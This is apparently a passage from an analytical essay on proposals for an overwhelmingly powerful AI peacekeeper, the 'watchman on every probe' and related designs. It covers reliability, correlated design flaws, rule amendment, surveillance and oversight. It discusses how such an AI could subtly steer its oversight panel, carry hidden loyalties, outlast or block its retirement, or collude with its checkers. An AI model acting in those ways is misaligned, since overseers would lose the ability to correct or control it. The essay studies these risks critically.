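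Distance is the main reason for putting a watchman in each colony. If one galaxy conquered another, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and they would have little reason to fight a distant war. Forethought cites an observation by Kevin Kohler that historical empires held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. Enforcement between galaxies would have to be local, and it would have to prevent violations because punishment would come too late.

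Forethought is concerned about three dangers that would remain even if each star system could defend itself. Colonies might waste huge amounts of energy racing to claim new territory. A colony might also create suffering on an astronomical scale, or set off a disaster that spreads everywhere, such as *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical change in empty space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

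The watchman's duties would include:

- keeping overwhelming power in its colony, and monitoring heavy industry and new superintelligences
- preventing theft of other people's resources, destruction of the universe and astronomical suffering
- letting no probe leave without a copy of the watchman, and enforcing limits on racing
- enforcing contracts between distant star systems when the parties ask for it
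- perhaps collecting taxes and spending them on public goods
- accepting changes to the rules from legitimate authorities

Enforcing contracts was part of Nozick's minimal state. It could matter a lot between stars, because someone who cheats a partner two million light-years away can profit for two million years before the partner finds out. Taxes for public goods go further than Nozick would have allowed. To collect them, the watchman would need to know what people own, and somebody would have to decide how to spend the money.

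This design shares an advantage with a kernel, which starts before any other program, so no program can take control before it does. A watchman that arrives with the first settlers could likewise supervise everything they build. Forethought warns against sending probes first and watchmen later, since a colony might outrun or overpower a watchman that came after it. On Earth, armies and AI companies already exist, so a watchman would have to overtake them. Even in space, it would have to stay ahead of its colony for as long as the rules applied.

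Forethought asks for "100% reliability", which it defines as an expected number of failures well below one across all civilisations and the whole future. It imagines billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, or at least 10¹⁵ systems, so each system's chance of failure over its entire future would have to be less than one in 10¹⁵. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software could make this possible. Nothing in the record of verified software supports a failure rate that low, because even seL4's proofs depend on assumptions about hardware that can fail.

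A reader of the forum version of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested more testing before anyone leaves the solar system. People's resources would grow tenfold at a time, with a pause after each step to see what went wrong. It might take about seven steps for people to reach their full share of the sun's energy. Growing in stages would reveal some failures while everyone was still close enough to respond, but it couldn't test what happens when messages take thousands of years to arrive.

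### Identical or varied watchmen

Forethought recognises that copying one design everywhere would create a single point of failure. If every watchman had the same bug, nobody could overrule them, because each would be the strongest power in its system. Using different designs would avoid this, but each added design increases the chance that at least one is flawed.

Suppose there are 1,000 watchmen, and each design independently has a 0.1% chance of a serious flaw. If all the watchmen are identical, they all fail together with probability 0.1%. If every watchman has its own design, the chance that at least one is flawed is

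1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

| Number of designs | Watchmen per design | At least one flawed | All flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 1.0% | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ |

Every row has an average of one flawed watchman, so varying the designs spreads failures out without reducing their average number. If one failure could destroy the universe, identical watchmen are far safer, because the chance of at least one failure is 0.1% rather than 63%. If a flawed watchman would only oppress its own colony, varied designs are safer in one important way, because they make it almost certain that most colonies stay free. Forethought's watchmen have to guard against both kinds of harm, and the best number of designs depends on which is more likely.

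Another option is to put several different watchmen in each system and let any one of them veto a dangerous act. With three independent designs, the chance that all are flawed would be only one in a billion. But a mistaken veto could block something harmless, and three watchmen can't each have overwhelming power over the other two. If they disagreed about whether one of them was faulty, they might go to war with each other in the colony.

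These calculations assume that designs fail independently, but there is good evidence against that. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor in a simplified missile-defence system. The students worked separately, using the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests before the main experiment.

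Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was only about 0.07%. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed. Some students had made the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

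The programmers were students and the programs were small, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. Still, different watchmen would probably have more in common than those programs did. Their designers might use similar training methods and data, and the watchmen would all enforce the same rules, so a mistake in the rules would affect them all.

If 1,000 designs share flaws, a complete failure becomes much more likely than one in 10³⁰⁰⁰. The chance that at least one watchman is flawed falls below 63%, because the same total number of flaws is concentrated in fewer cases. Variety therefore offers less protection against a general failure than the simple calculation suggests, but also carries less risk of an isolated one.

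### Interpreting and changing the rules

Rules short enough for rival governments to agree on will leave many cases open. The night-watchman post proposes a court-like body of people, AIs or people with AI advisers to decide what the rules mean. The watchman could also simulate such a panel and do what the panel would have agreed on, or work out a fair bargain among the world's powers, weighted by their strength.

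A real panel may be too slow to rule on an invasion that has already started. A simulated panel would be fast, but the watchman would then be predicting the decisions that are supposed to limit it, and nobody could check a prediction without asking the real panel. Simulations might be reasonable in emergencies, with real people reviewing them afterwards. Bargains in proportion to each country's strength would give every country a reason to become more powerful before the next dispute.

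The proposals also differ on how the rules could change and when the AI's authority would end.

| Proposal | Who could change the rules | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Sysop | The AI that creates it decides what system to have | No date |
| AI Nanny | Nobody directly, but it must consider arguments that it has misread its goals | Within 200 years |
| Security services | Left open | Left open |
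| Night-watchman for Earth | A consensus of the major powers | When the major powers agree to retire it |
| Watchman on every probe | Legitimate authorities, for example through a vote of everyone | Perhaps when galaxies lose contact |

A consensus rule protects the watchman from a temporary majority, but it also lets one country stop the others from fixing a bad rule. The post warns against naming the United States and China in the procedure, because they may not matter in a hundred years. If the procedure doesn't name countries, someone would have to decide which ones count as major powers, and that decision would determine who holds root authority.

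The post cites the US Constitution as an encouraging example, because its framers compromised over the slave trade and over how to represent large and small states. The example is also a warning about how long such compromises can last. The Constitution barred amendments to its slave-trade clause only until 1808, about 20 years, but more than two centuries later it still prohibits taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. If the founding powers allowed an exception for Chinese action against Taiwan, as the post suggests they might have to, the exception's expiry date could matter as much as its wording.

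Setting an expiry date for the whole system is difficult too. Goertzel calls his 200-year limit somewhat arbitrary. If people solved the problem after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, and if they hadn't solved it by the end, they might start the Nanny again. The Nanny would also have to end its own rule, since nobody else could force it to.

The expansion of the universe will eventually carry galaxies so far apart that nothing in one can affect another. Forethought suggests that the watchmen could switch themselves off at that point, because a disaster could no longer spread. Distant colonies would also have stopped receiving changes to the rules by then, so a watchman that stayed on would enforce the last version forever. But switching it off would leave nobody to prevent a cruel government from creating suffering in its own galaxy.

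Expiry and amendment are answers to the objection that a watchman would lock in the choices of the people who built it. Forethought calls its plan a lock-in event, though perhaps close to the smallest that would prevent catastrophe. The Earth proposal is more optimistic, because its watchman doesn't decide how to divide the universe. But a commenter pointed out that the founders can't leave that question entirely to future generations. Countries now negotiate knowing that war is a last resort. If the watchman prohibits war, the outcome when talks fail depends on the rules it enforces. On Earth it could protect existing property, but nobody owns most of space, so the founders would have to choose a default, and whoever benefits from it could refuse every later offer.

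### Dividing the watchman's job

The night-watchman post suggests splitting the watchman into three systems. One would choose an action, another would check that it was within the remit, and a third would carry it out. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of requiring two keys for a sensitive act. The checker should be able to refuse actions but not propose them, so that it can't gradually take over the planning.

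If the same company trains all three systems in the same way, the checker may approve exactly the mistakes that the planner makes, which is the weakness Knight and Leveson found. The system with the weapons also needs a reason to obey a refusal, since neither of the others could force it to.

A different split would assign each system one kind of threat to prevent, such as biological weapons, unsafe AI or war between states. The system that looks for dangerous viruses would then not need weapons that can defeat an army. But the system that controls AI would still have to be able to stop any rival, including the other enforcement systems if they went wrong, so it would probably end up with most of the power.

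The United States and China might also build separate watchmen. In the post, a Chinese watchman oversees the United States and its allies, and an American one oversees everyone else. This could work if the governments trust their own engineers more than a joint project, but it fails in the most dangerous cases. If the American watchman tried to prevent an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese one tried to stop it from intervening, the result would be the conflict that both were built to prevent.

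### Getting governments to agree

Great powers would have to give up the option of using force, which is a large part of what makes them great powers. The night-watchman post argues, however, that a war between them could be so destructive that many different compromises would be better than no agreement. That is plausible for nuclear war or engineered viruses, but less convincing for a country that expects to win a small war against a neighbour.

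Another commenter asked why countries would need an AI to keep the peace, since they could already agree to retaliate jointly against anyone who broke a treaty. The commenter suspected that they don't because they haven't decided what they want to commit to. An AI enforcer wouldn't help them decide, but it could carry out the agreement impartially and not use its surveillance for other purposes, which no existing government can credibly promise.

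To trust that enforcer, each country would need to see that its training followed the agreed rules and that nobody had given it a hidden loyalty. The post expresses hope for something about half as good as complete transparency. Goertzel argued that developers wouldn't dare add a secret override, because rivals might kidnap and torture them for the password. His other suggestion, an open international project, seems a better safeguard.

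### Surveillance and concentrated power

The watchman needs to see enough to prevent the acts it prohibits. Armies are easy to see, but someone could make a dangerous virus in a small laboratory. The night-watchman post guesses that detecting bioterrorism would be a little harder than detecting an invasion, but doesn't estimate how many homes and laboratories the watchman would have to observe. Forethought thinks its watchmen might have to monitor every large industrial facility. It would accept looser checks on minor offences, such as avoiding a galactic tax, than on attempts to destroy the universe.

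Forethought says that no present government should have this surveillance power, because a system for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. A commenter on the Earth proposal suggested AI inspectors that search widely for one type of weapon, report only on that, and then have their memories erased. This would be an advantage over human inspectors, who can't forget what they have seen. Another commenter replied that people would doubt the promised limits, and that governments would be tempted to extend the searches once they had become normal. That worry is hard to dismiss given the history of emergency powers and software permissions. Erasing an inspector's memory also doesn't stop someone from changing its instructions before the next search.

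Concentrated power is dangerous even if the peacekeeping AI's builders have good intentions. Yudkowsky and Goertzel both replied that power tends to corrupt humans because of how human psychology evolved, and that an AI needn't share this tendency. That is a fair answer to the claim that every powerful mind becomes a tyrant, but an AI can abuse its power for other reasons, including a mistake in its training.

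Goertzel expected advanced AI to have an explicit list of goals that designers could write and inspect. He conceded that limiting an AI to a nanny's role might be harder if its designers poorly understood its internal workings, and today's language models are much closer to that description. A commenter on the Earth proposal also cited experiments in which models trained narrowly on insecure code gave hostile answers on unrelated subjects. The commenter inferred that any peacekeeping AI would probably have values beyond its job, so countries couldn't count on its neutrality. The experiments used deliberately harmful examples, so they don't show that careful training would fail in the same way, but they still make it seem unlikely that an AI would have no values outside its job.

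Because the post assumes that alignment is solved, some readers asked why people who can build a trustworthy night-watchman shouldn't instead build an AI that makes the world as good as possible. The best answer is Drexler's point about human values. Governments that can't agree on a good future may still agree that they don't want a nuclear war. People would also probably have more room to correct a mistake in a list of prohibitions than one in a complete plan for the world.

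### Governors that outthink the governed

An AI that keeps its position as enforcer by being smarter than everyone else will also be smarter than the people who oversee it. Goertzel compares the Nanny's task to a clever person supervising a room full of chimps, to explain why nobody could secretly build a stronger AI. The comparison applies equally well to oversight, since the chimps couldn't tell whether their supervisor was following its instructions.

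An interpretation panel would depend on the watchman for much of its evidence. The watchman could influence the panel without lying, by choosing which threats to describe first, and the panel might never notice. The designers of an operating system kernel don't face this risk because the kernel, though more powerful than any other program on the machine, is simple enough for people to understand. The night-watchman proposals need a system that is more powerful than everyone else because it is harder to understand, or at least because it thinks better.

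Other AIs could check the peacekeeping AI. Drexler expects that people will be able to run many systems of similar ability and have them compete and criticise each other, and he thinks they can be arranged so that collusion breaks down easily. This is more promising than relying on unaided humans, but the critics would need access to the peacekeeping AI's reasoning, and people would need a way to act on a warning. A peacekeeping AI with overwhelming force could prevent both.

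Forethought therefore says it "would probably oppose" the watchman if nobody can provide strong guarantees that it would enforce only the narrow code. It thinks people will probably be able to build provably secure AI with a precisely specified remit, and it mentions work on *structured transparency*, which aims to let an inspector learn one permitted fact without seeing anything else. Nobody has yet written the specification needed to prove that the watchman is secure.
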